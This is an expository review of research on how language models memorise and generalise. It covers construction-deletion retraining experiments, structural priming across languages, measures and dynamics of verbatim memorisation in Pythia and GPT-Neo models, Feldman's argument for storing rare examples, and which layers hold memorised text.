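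The frequency effect is consistent with holistic storage, but the new probes do not entirely rule out meaning as the explanation. Half of the probes' positive examples were still prepositions, and neither probe had examples of "up" as part of a phrasal verb. Rare combinations may more often be literal, as in "hobbled up the hill", where "up" is a preposition. Comparing common and rare phrases that use "up" in the same sense would be a stricter test. Even a clear result would show only that the models store two-word phrases, not that they store sentences. Houghton and colleagues tested the models after training, but they saved a checkpoint every 20 million tokens, so others could trace when the hidden states for common phrases begin to diverge.

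### Retraining without a construction

Changing the test always leaves some doubt about what the model was trained on. Suppose a trained model correctly prefers "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days". Its training text contained similar phrases, such as "a lovely three weeks", and less similar ones, such as "a few days", and it may have learned the preference from either. The model's answers can't separate the effects of the two, but retraining can. If researchers delete one kind of phrase, keep everything else as similar as possible and train again, they can attribute a reliable change in the results to the deletion. This applies the counterfactual measure of memorisation to a construction instead of a single sentence.

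Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, edited training text to study phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02 per cent of its utterances. They trained small transformers with and without these examples, three times each, and added other text to the edited corpus so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

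The test used 2,027 sentences that human readers had found clearly acceptable and that did not share their phrases with the training text. Each had four faulty versions, with the adjective and numeral swapped, or with the article, the adjective or the numeral missing. The researchers scored each version by

score = (1 / length) × log [p(phrase | preceding words) / p(phrase from word frequencies alone)]

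which prevents common words from giving a phrase an advantage. A model passed an item only if the correct version beat all four others.

Models trained on the full corpus passed 70 per cent of items, and those trained without any examples of the construction passed 47 per cent. Models based on counts of two-word or four-word sequences passed none. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25 per cent, or one half to the fourth power. That treats the four comparisons as independent, but all of them involve the same correct version. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20 per cent of the time, which is still well below 47 per cent.

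The researchers also replaced the deleted phrases with ungrammatical ones, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on these passed only 37 per cent of the tests for the ungrammatical order. The other models did better on the correct order, even though they had never seen it, so something else in English must support "a beautiful five days". The search might have missed some correct phrases, but this is an unlikely explanation. To simulate such misses, the researchers put about 300 ungrammatical phrases in the corpus, and the results hardly changed.

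To find that support, Misra and Mahowald deleted other phrases as well:

| Also removed from the training text | Number in the corpus | Effect on scores for the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few plums" and similar | 55,373 | clear fall |
| These and cases such as "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | large fall |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" | 571,874 | large fall |
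| The same amount of text, chosen at random | 571,874 | smaller than for the targeted deletions |

The models had evidently learned from phrases in which a plural measure behaves like a singular noun, which is abstraction across constructions as well as words. But another large effect came from a much simpler pattern, that adjectives follow "a" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do. A model could learn this as a local pattern of word classes without connecting "a beautiful five days" to any other construction. The deletion that produced this effect was also the only one that clearly affected the four-word counts.

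Misra and Mahowald also divided the original examples into halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of adjectives, numerals and nouns and the other with a narrow range. Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new examples than models trained on the narrow half, except when only the numerals differed in variety. A model that only reused stored examples word for word would gain nothing from either half when scoring new phrases.

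In research on language acquisition, direct evidence for a construction means encounters with the construction itself, and indirect evidence means information from which the learner has to infer it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) applies this distinction to language models. Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed the direct evidence for much more common constructions from the training text, a method they called filtered corpus training. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which has a chapter on the method, gives the example of subjects modified by a prepositional phrase, as in "The plate near the glasses breaks". The filtering had little effect on judgements of grammaticality by either recurrent networks or transformers.

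These models can't have copied their answers from sentences of the deleted type, but the filtered text may still have contained most of what they needed. The filter keeps objects followed by the same kind of phrase, as in "She broke the plate near the glasses", and subjects followed by other material, as in "The plate that fell broke". A model that treats noun phrases alike in every position could combine the two. Showing that it did so would require removing these sentences too, and each further deletion makes the text less like English. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction without training a new model for every deletion.

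Researchers have mostly retrained models on edited text to explain what finished models know. Comparing checkpoints from these training runs could also show the order in which models learn. If models trained with and without a construction improved together at first and then separated, the early gains would have come from indirect evidence and the later ones from direct examples. If the models separated early and then converged, that would support the view that they start by learning from the examples themselves.

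### Structural priming

After reading "The cook shows a hat to the boxer", people are more likely to use or expect "gives a hat to the swimmer" than "gives the swimmer a hat". Messenger and colleagues used this effect, called structural priming, to argue that people represent sentence structure abstractly. Language models also show structural priming. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) argues that if structure affects behaviour independently of content, it is probably part of what the listener or model represents.

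In Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, the measure for a target sentence T with "to", and an alternative T′ without it, is

share of T after prime P = p(T | P) / [p(T | P) + p(T′ | P)]

If the share is 0.6 after a prime with "to" and 0.5 after a prime without it, the priming effect is 0.1. T and T′ describe the same event and differ mainly in structure, so a general preference for their shared words has little influence on the result.

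Shared words between prime and target are a bigger problem. Both might contain "hat", and a model that tends to repeat words would then seem to repeat the structure. Researchers can vary the nouns and verbs, but in English the word "to" remains, and repeating it is enough to favour the matching structure. Using a prime in one language and a target in another removes most of this overlap. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) was the first study to do this with transformers. It also points out that priming, unlike a probe's score, shows that the structure affects the model's predictions.

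*Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023) raised the question of how much training a Dutch–English model needs before such priming occurs. Arnett and colleagues studied this in 16 GPT-2 models, each pairing English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Each model trained on one language for 64,000 steps, then for another 64,000 on either both languages equally or the second language alone.

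In the Dutch–English experiments that the researchers followed most closely, there was no priming between languages before the model began training on the second language. A stable effect appeared as early as 600 steps later, when the model had seen 4.9 million tokens of the second language. That is about 1 per cent of the second-language text that a model trained on both languages would eventually see. Scores on a test of English grammar jumped at the same time.

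Models that switched entirely to the second language became much worse at predicting the first. Priming was weaker but still present in the models with Dutch and Spanish, and mostly disappeared in those with Polish and Greek. A model can therefore retain structure shared by two languages after it stops predicting one of them well, at least when the languages are similar.

Translation-like links between words could explain part of the effect. If training places the Dutch word "van" close to "of", a Dutch phrase with "van" might raise the probability of "of" much as "of" itself would. Greek is a useful check because it shares almost no tokens with English and marks the passive with a verb ending where English uses a phrase like "is chased". Models trained on both languages together showed significant priming between Greek and English passives in both directions. But Greek passives, like English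 ones, introduce the agent with a preposition, so this test still leaves one pair of matching words.

*Beetle* (2026) repeated the Dutch–English experiment on possessives, such as "the nun's egg" and "the egg of the nun". Some models were trained on a corpus of roughly human scale and others on a larger web corpus. Priming was robust in both groups, with one marginal exception among the larger-corpus models.

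Arnett and colleagues' curves give evidence about when the models began to share structure with a second language. By then the models had spent half their training on the first language, and may have acquired its abstract structure long before. Researchers could study that earlier period by measuring priming within one language at each checkpoint, once with the same verb in prime and target and once with different verbs. A model that learns items first should show priming with repeated verbs before it shows priming with different verbs. As with GPT-2's verb classes, however, that order alone would not show that the model learned items first.

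## When and where exact sentences are stored

To find out when a model becomes able to recite a particular training text, researchers give the text's opening to successive checkpoints and check whether each one can recite the rest. They look for where the text is stored by changing parts of the network and checking whether it can still recite the text.

### Completing the opening of a text

In these tests the model usually generates text by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from the training text of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They counted a paragraph as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The model reproduced 442 paragraphs this way. For 12,422 others it matched no more than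 ten tokens before its first mistake, and only 586 fell in between.

Exact matching is sensitive to small differences. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tested sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by Pythia models. They used 32 tokens as the prompt and checked whether the next 32 matched exactly. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the sequences failed, though only a few tokens were wrong. Eichin and colleagues suspect that small numerical differences between computers and software caused the errors. Exact matching can also make gradual learning look sudden, and may have done so with Pythia's quiz answers. If errors are independent, raising accuracy per token from 95 to 99 per cent raises the chance of getting all 32 tokens right from 19 to 72 per cent.

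Some researchers therefore give credit for partial matches. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, used the share of tokens in the continuation that the model gets right:

memorisation score = number of matching tokens / length of the continuation

The length of the continuation can also change the result of a comparison. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared ordinary training with training in which the model also learns to fill gaps in a text. The gap-filling models more often recovered short or partly matching passages, while the ordinary models more often gave high confidence to long exact ones. A test that uses only one length could therefore make either kind of training look more prone to memorisation.

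A model may also recite a different text from the one in the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that the open model Comma gave the true continuation in about 2 per cent of its responses, but that 13.6 per cent contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the training text. Checking only for the expected continuation would miss most of these.

### Text that a model can complete without storing it

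Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined sequences that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorised. Only 6 per cent of them occurred less than once in every 5 million training examples. The researchers read these rarer sequences to see how the model could complete them. Of these, 54 per cent were templates, and the prompt usually supplied the part that varied, which might be the name in a licence notice. Variants of other texts, for example with different spacing or punctuation, made up 21 per cent. Another 17 per cent continued a pattern such as a sequence of numbers, and the remaining 8 per cent combined common patterns. The model could complete some of the sequences before they had occurred in its training.

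Comparing models trained with and without a text helps to identify memorised text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared 400 models trained on different subsets of the data, and scored each example by how much training on it raised next-token accuracy. Scores grew with the number of passes over the data, but 85 per cent of examples never scored above 0.2, which means that training on them improved their prediction only a little.

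Huang and colleagues made the comparison with less compute. They took a Pythia checkpoint and continued its training twice, on almost identical data. One copy, the treatment model, was also trained on new sequences at regular intervals, while the control model was not. The sequences came from web pages newer than Pythia's training text, and the researchers checked that they had little overlap with it. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the sequences that the treatment model had memorised, which suggests that a model that learns to recite a passage by training on it need not have stored every word.

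### Why a learner may have to store rare cases

Storing individual examples may be necessary for good performance on new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this argument for classification, where a learner assigns a label to each example. He defined the memorisation of a label as

P(correct label | example in training set) − P(correct label | example left out)

Suppose the data contain many kinds of example, most of them rare, and the label for one kind can't be worked out from the others. Some kinds will occur exactly once in a training set of n examples. A few of these are so rare that they probably won't appear again, but others have a frequency of around 1/n and probably will. One occurrence isn't enough to distinguish the two groups, so a learner that ignores every kind it has seen only once will make avoidable mistakes on those that recur.

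Feldman showed that the cost is at least

extra error ≥ v × number of single examples the learner gets wrong

where both sides are averages over possible datasets, and v is the average true frequency of the kinds that occur exactly once. With 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, v is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest kind. About 17 per cent of the examples are single. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary, when the lowest possible rate is about 15 per cent.

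In a language model, the next word can serve as the label. A learner that has seen "absolve" only once, in "The court absolved him of blame", can't infer "of" from similar verbs, because people say "forgave him for" and "excused him from". Remembering the preposition will help if the verb comes up again. Likewise, partial pooling gives a single observation more weight when the members of its group differ greatly.

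But the learner doesn't need to remember the court or the blame. Feldman's argument supports item-specific knowledge, which is much weaker than verbatim memorisation. Huang and colleagues point out that, unlike the cases in his theory, the texts that language models recite are typically neither rare nor noisy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare cases can contribute directly to generalisation, because a model can combine them to handle new ones.

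### Memorisation before overfitting

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found that language models can memorise training text before they overfit, contrary to a common assumption. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. The study used models of 125 million to 13 billion weights. On a Wikipedia corpus of 103 million tokens, the larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90 per cent of the text, and they memorised more of it before their performance on new text began to decline.

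Tirumala and colleagues counted a token as memorised whenever the model ranked it first, which is the same as measuring accuracy on the training text, as they acknowledge. By this measure, a model that predicts "York" after "New" counts as having memorised "York" in every training sentence that contains "New York". Before overfitting begins, the model also improves on new text, so some of the rise in training accuracy must come from general knowledge. Subtracting accuracy on new text would give a better estimate of memorisation.

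The same problem affects the finding that models predict the right part of speech before the right word. A model that correctly predicts "cat" has also predicted a noun, so accuracy on parts of speech can never be lower than accuracy on words. The order of the two accuracy curves is therefore not evidence that models learn parts of speech first.

Another experiment by Tirumala and colleagues gives better evidence of storage. They put a unique number in front of every training passage, and the model learned the passages faster. Adding the numbers required a larger vocabulary, but enlarging the vocabulary alone helped less. An arbitrary number can help predict a passage only if the model has linked the two. They suggest that names and numerals in ordinary text may help in the same way, since models learned nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives.

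Tirumala's team also tracked forgetting. After a model stopped training on a passage, its accuracy on that passage fell, but only to a certain level, which was higher in larger models. By contrast, *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (2025) reports that larger Pythia models memorised new text more slowly and forgot more of what they had already memorised. Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala's team that larger models forget less, but not that they memorise faster. These studies define memorisation differently, and a model can lose the exact wording of a passage while still predicting most of its tokens.

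### Whether better models store text more easily

Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints were better at storing new sentences, the opposite of what one might expect if training moved a model from memorising to abstracting. They continued training Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, inserting each new sequence once every 50,000 examples. They then measured the longest stretch that each checkpoint could reproduce after 40 occurrences for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches, and the larger model reproduced longer stretches than the smaller one despite seeing each sequence half as many times.

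This could be because a model with more general knowledge of language has less to store for each sentence. If an early checkpoint needs 8 bits per token to encode a 32-token sentence and a later one needs 4, the early checkpoint has to store 256 bits to recite the sentence with certainty and the later one 128. To test whether familiar structure matters, Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each sequence. In all but one comparison, the models reproduced longer stretches of the original sequences than of the shuffled ones.

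However, later checkpoints also stored the shuffled sequences better, even though grammar helps little with them. These sequences still contained ordinary words, so knowing which words are common might have helped. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, removed this possible advantage by training transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90 per cent of its digits correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

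Some sequences occurred much more often than others. The sequence of rank k came up with probability proportional to 1/k, and the number of presentations it needed before the model memorised it fell roughly as

n_k ∝ 1 / k^α

where α was about 0.7 in models with 12 layers and 0.85 in models with one. With α = 0.7, a sequence ten times rarer than another needed only about a fifth as many presentations. The rare sequences reached the 90 per cent mark later in training, and every sequence holds the same 100 bits, so later presentations must have stored more. If the amount stored per presentation grows with training time t as t^β, then

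β = α / (1 − α)

which is about 2.3 for α = 0.7. At that rate, a presentation stores about five times as much after twice as much training.

To test this directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences after seeing each one only once. The researchers call this meta-memorisation, because practice at memorising makes a model better at it.

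Huang and colleagues found that after seeing a sequence once in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9B Pythia model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it on average, or about 5 if the sequence was shuffled. With larger batches, it reproduced fewer tokens of the original sequences, and Pythia's own training used batches of 1,024. Models are therefore unlikely to store complete copies of most sentences that occur once in their training corpus, at least up to this model size.

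These experiments suggest that a model becomes better at storing text partly because it knows more about language and partly because it improves at storage itself. Both make it less plausible that abstraction simply replaces memorisation during training, because progress in abstraction can make memorisation easier. But Huang and colleagues measured how readily a checkpoint stores a sentence that researchers repeat to it. This differs from how much of its ordinary training text a model stores at each stage, which depends mostly on how often sentences recur.

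### Bursts of memorisation

Patterns in the data also affect when a model memorises sequences. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, trained models for several passes over mixtures of datasets. The models memorised each dataset in a distinct burst, and the bursts came in a consistent order, rather than accumulating sequences at a steady rate or retaining only the most recent ones. Panwar and colleagues conclude that each dataset has its own patterns, and that a model memorises the dataset's sequences by finding them. Easily learned patterns tended to help with new data too, while more complex ones did not.

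A model can suddenly start reciting many sequences correctly because it has learned something they share. A single measure of recall would not distinguish this from storing each sequence separately. Testing the model on new sequences from the same dataset at each checkpoint would help to tell the two apart, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars.

Panwar and colleagues also found that larger models may memorise later than smaller ones when the data have weak patterns or none. They call this overthinking. This result seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that larger models memorised random digits sooner, so model size alone doesn't determine how soon a model memorises.

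### Repeated and rare sequences in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues asked why some sequences seem to need many repetitions to be memorised and others hardly any. They divided memorised sequences into recited ones, which occur more than five times in Pythia's training text, and recollected ones, which occur up to five times. They compared each group with sequences of similar frequency that the finished model could not complete. Each of the four groups had 32 sequences, mostly ordinary English because they had removed code and repetitive text.

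In Pythia-1B, by step 256 the loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on the comparison groups, and by step 1,000 the loss on recollected sequences had too. By step 10,000 the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80 per cent of positions in the memorised sequences, almost twice the share in the comparison groups. Its scores on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, levelled off between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation and basic grammatical competence develop in parallel.

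For the recollected sequences, the early separation is unlikely to be due to memorisation. Step 1,000 comes after only 0.7 per cent of Pythia's training. If five copies of a sequence are scattered at random through the training text, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the model has been trained on any of them by then. The loss was probably lower because these sequences were easier to predict, or because the model had already been trained on near-copies that the count missed. Eichin and colleagues had no control model trained without the sequences, which would have shown whether the separation depended on training on them.

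Their main method breaks down the change in loss on a sequence at each training step. Let g be the gradient of that loss, which shows how the loss responds to a change in each weight, and let u be a contribution to the update, which training subtracts from the weights. Then

change in loss ≈ − (length of g) × (length of u) × cos(g, u)

The cosine is the alignment. The update makes the sequence easier to predict if the alignment is positive and harder if it is negative. With lengths of 2 and 0.01, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.006. The table gives approximate alignments for Pythia-1B over most of training.

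| Sequences | Occurrences in training | Alignment with training on the sequence itself | Alignment with training on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative and falling |
| Recollected | up to 5 | 0.25 | near zero |
| Not memorised | either | 0.18 | near zero |

Training on other text tends to make recited sequences harder to predict. Eichin and colleagues infer that repetition is needed to restore them. In their view, recollected sequences need little repetition because the model stores them in directions that other training hardly disturbs.

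Another explanation is that the model never stored most of the recollected sequences as particular texts. If it completes them from templates and common phrases, training on other text should not erase this ability, because the same templates and phrases help predict that text too. Huang and colleagues' analysis of rare sequences supports this explanation. Recollected sequences align more with their own updates than sequences the model couldn't complete do. This is some evidence for storage, but it could also reflect a difference in style or predictability between the two groups.

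The method also relies on approximations. Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated one part of it and left out another. They simulated an update at each checkpoint instead of tracing the actual occurrences of a sequence.

### Which layers hold the text

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested a hypothesis from image recognition that lower layers compute general features and higher layers memorise exceptions. The title refers to the order of the layers, not the order of learning. The tests covered 12 language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Dankers and Titov gave 15 per cent of the training examples a wrong label and trained four pretrained models, each with 12 layers, until the models had learned nearly all the labels. A model can learn a wrong label only by memorising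 it, although this means storing a label for a text and not the words of the text.

To find where the model had memorised the wrong labels, the researchers replaced layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels, or reset layers and retrained them on correctly labelled examples. Changing a single layer usually made the model forget less than 15 per cent of the wrong labels. In two tasks they examined closely, removing the memorisation completely required changing 7 to 10 layers. The most important layers differed between tasks. Higher layers mattered more in tasks where the model generalised better to new data, so the hypothesis from image recognition holds only in part.

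Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models in which they had restricted memorisation to two known layers. Replacing and retraining layers identified those layers almost perfectly. Gradients and probes ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

Research on verbatim memorisation points more consistently to lower layers, though much of it relies on gradients. In Stoehr and colleagues' study of GPT-Neo, the gradients for memorised paragraphs were more concentrated in lower layers than those for other paragraphs. One attention head in a low layer stood out and attended mainly to rare words. Rare words in the prompt also mattered. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, made the model match 45 fewer tokens of the original text.

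Stoehr and colleagues then adjusted only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients. This removed memorised paragraphs at least as well as adjusting all the weights, while adjusting a random 0.1 per cent did not work. But changing a weight can disrupt the recitation of a text even if that weight does not store the text. Dankers and Titov cite evidence that how well a fact can be edited in a layer is unrelated to whether localisation methods place the fact there.

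In Eichin and colleagues' study, the alignments pointed to the lower layers, and especially to the feed-forward blocks. But the network's most influential weights, which the researchers set to zero, were mostly in attention layers. Disabling a single attention head stopped recitation in models of up to a billion weights. One possible explanation is that attention collects the words that identify a text, while feed-forward blocks supply what comes next. Recitation would then fail if either stopped working. Nguyen and colleagues found this division in their one-layer models. After a model had forgotten its first set of random sequences, restoring only its old feed-forward weights brought accuracy on those sequences back above chance.

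Sequences that the one-layer models had never trained on could also be identified from the models' vectors, in keeping with Nikolaou and colleagues' proof. Nguyen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise 1,000 such sequences. The classifiers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy early in training when given the output of attention, but stayed well below 50 per cent when given the output of the feed-forward block, which is used to predict the next digit.

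In large models, storage also seems to depend on general computations. Huang and colleagues gave their treatment and control models the same prompt and copied vectors from the treatment model into the control. At each block, they compared copying only the block's input with copying its output as well:

R = (success with input − success without) / (success with output − success without)

The control model succeeds when it predicts the next memorised token. If its success rate is 10 per cent without the input, 40 per cent with it and 60 per cent with the output, R is 0.6. A high R means that the control model's own block, which has never trained on the text, produces most of the improvement that the treatment model's block does. R was above 0.5 for most attention and feed-forward blocks. It was about 0.3 for a few blocks in the lower layers, and these blocks probably hold more of the stored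 text.

These transfers produced only one or two memorised tokens, and rarely four, so no single vector held the whole passage. Many later tokens did not depend on the original prompt. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening one, as it would in any sentence. The model seems to store some parts of a passage and reconstruct the rest from general patterns of language, which may be why exact text is hard to remove. After two methods of unlearning, GPT-Neo could still reproduce 22 per cent of the sequences in full, or 56 per cent when Huang and colleagues also tried altered versions of the prompts.

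### Clusters of memorised sentences

Chen, Han and Miyao found that Pythia's vectors for sentences with similar memorisation scores were close together. Groups with different scores were further apart in larger models. They suggest that a sentence near a memorised one may be a partly memorised paraphrase of it.

Genre or the certainty of the model's predictions could explain the clusters more simply. Text that models reproduce verbatim often belongs to particular genres, such as licences and lists, and sentences from the same genre would have similar vectors even in a model that had memorised none of them. The same study also found that the model's predictions were more certain when it was generating memorised text. At the last layer, those predictions follow directly from the hidden state, so vectors could cluster by how certain the predictions are, whatever the reason for that certainty.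 Comparing the same sentences in a control model, or at a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them, would show whether memorisation causes the clusters.

### Copying from the current text

A model can also reproduce words exactly because they occur earlier in the text it is reading. Its weights then need to hold only a way of copying, and the words themselves come from the hidden states of the current text. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, traced this ability in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They wrote short stories in which someone reads a list of three arbitrary nouns, such as "patience, notion, movie", takes a break and reads the list again. For each noun, they measured

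retrieval = 1 − loss at second occurrence / loss at first occurrence

If the loss on a noun is 12 bits the first time and 0.6 bits the second, retrieval is 95 per cent, because the loss has fallen by that proportion. In a control where the second list had different nouns, the loss changed by less than 10 per cent, so the improvement came from the repetition and not from having more context.

Retrieval began to rise after about 1 billion training tokens. In all but the two smallest models, it levelled off at about 4 billion, just over 1 per cent of training, and ended near 100 per cent. In Bayazit and colleagues' tests, Pythia-1B passed 90 per cent on subject–verb agreement at about the same point, though the timing alone doesn't show that either ability depends on the other. Around this time, models retrieved concrete nouns better than abstract ones, but by the end of training all except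 the two smallest retrieved both kinds about equally well. They did so in combinations that were unlikely to have occurred in training, so the ability is abstract in that respect, even though its output is an exact copy.

Copying can also produce false positives in tests of verbatim memorisation. If the prompt contains the start of the continuation, a model that has never trained on the text may be able to complete it. Huang and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, and Eichin and colleagues removed sequences with repeated parts. This precaution is particularly important when comparing checkpoints, because recall could otherwise appear to rise sharply at around 1 per cent of training just because the model had learned to copy.
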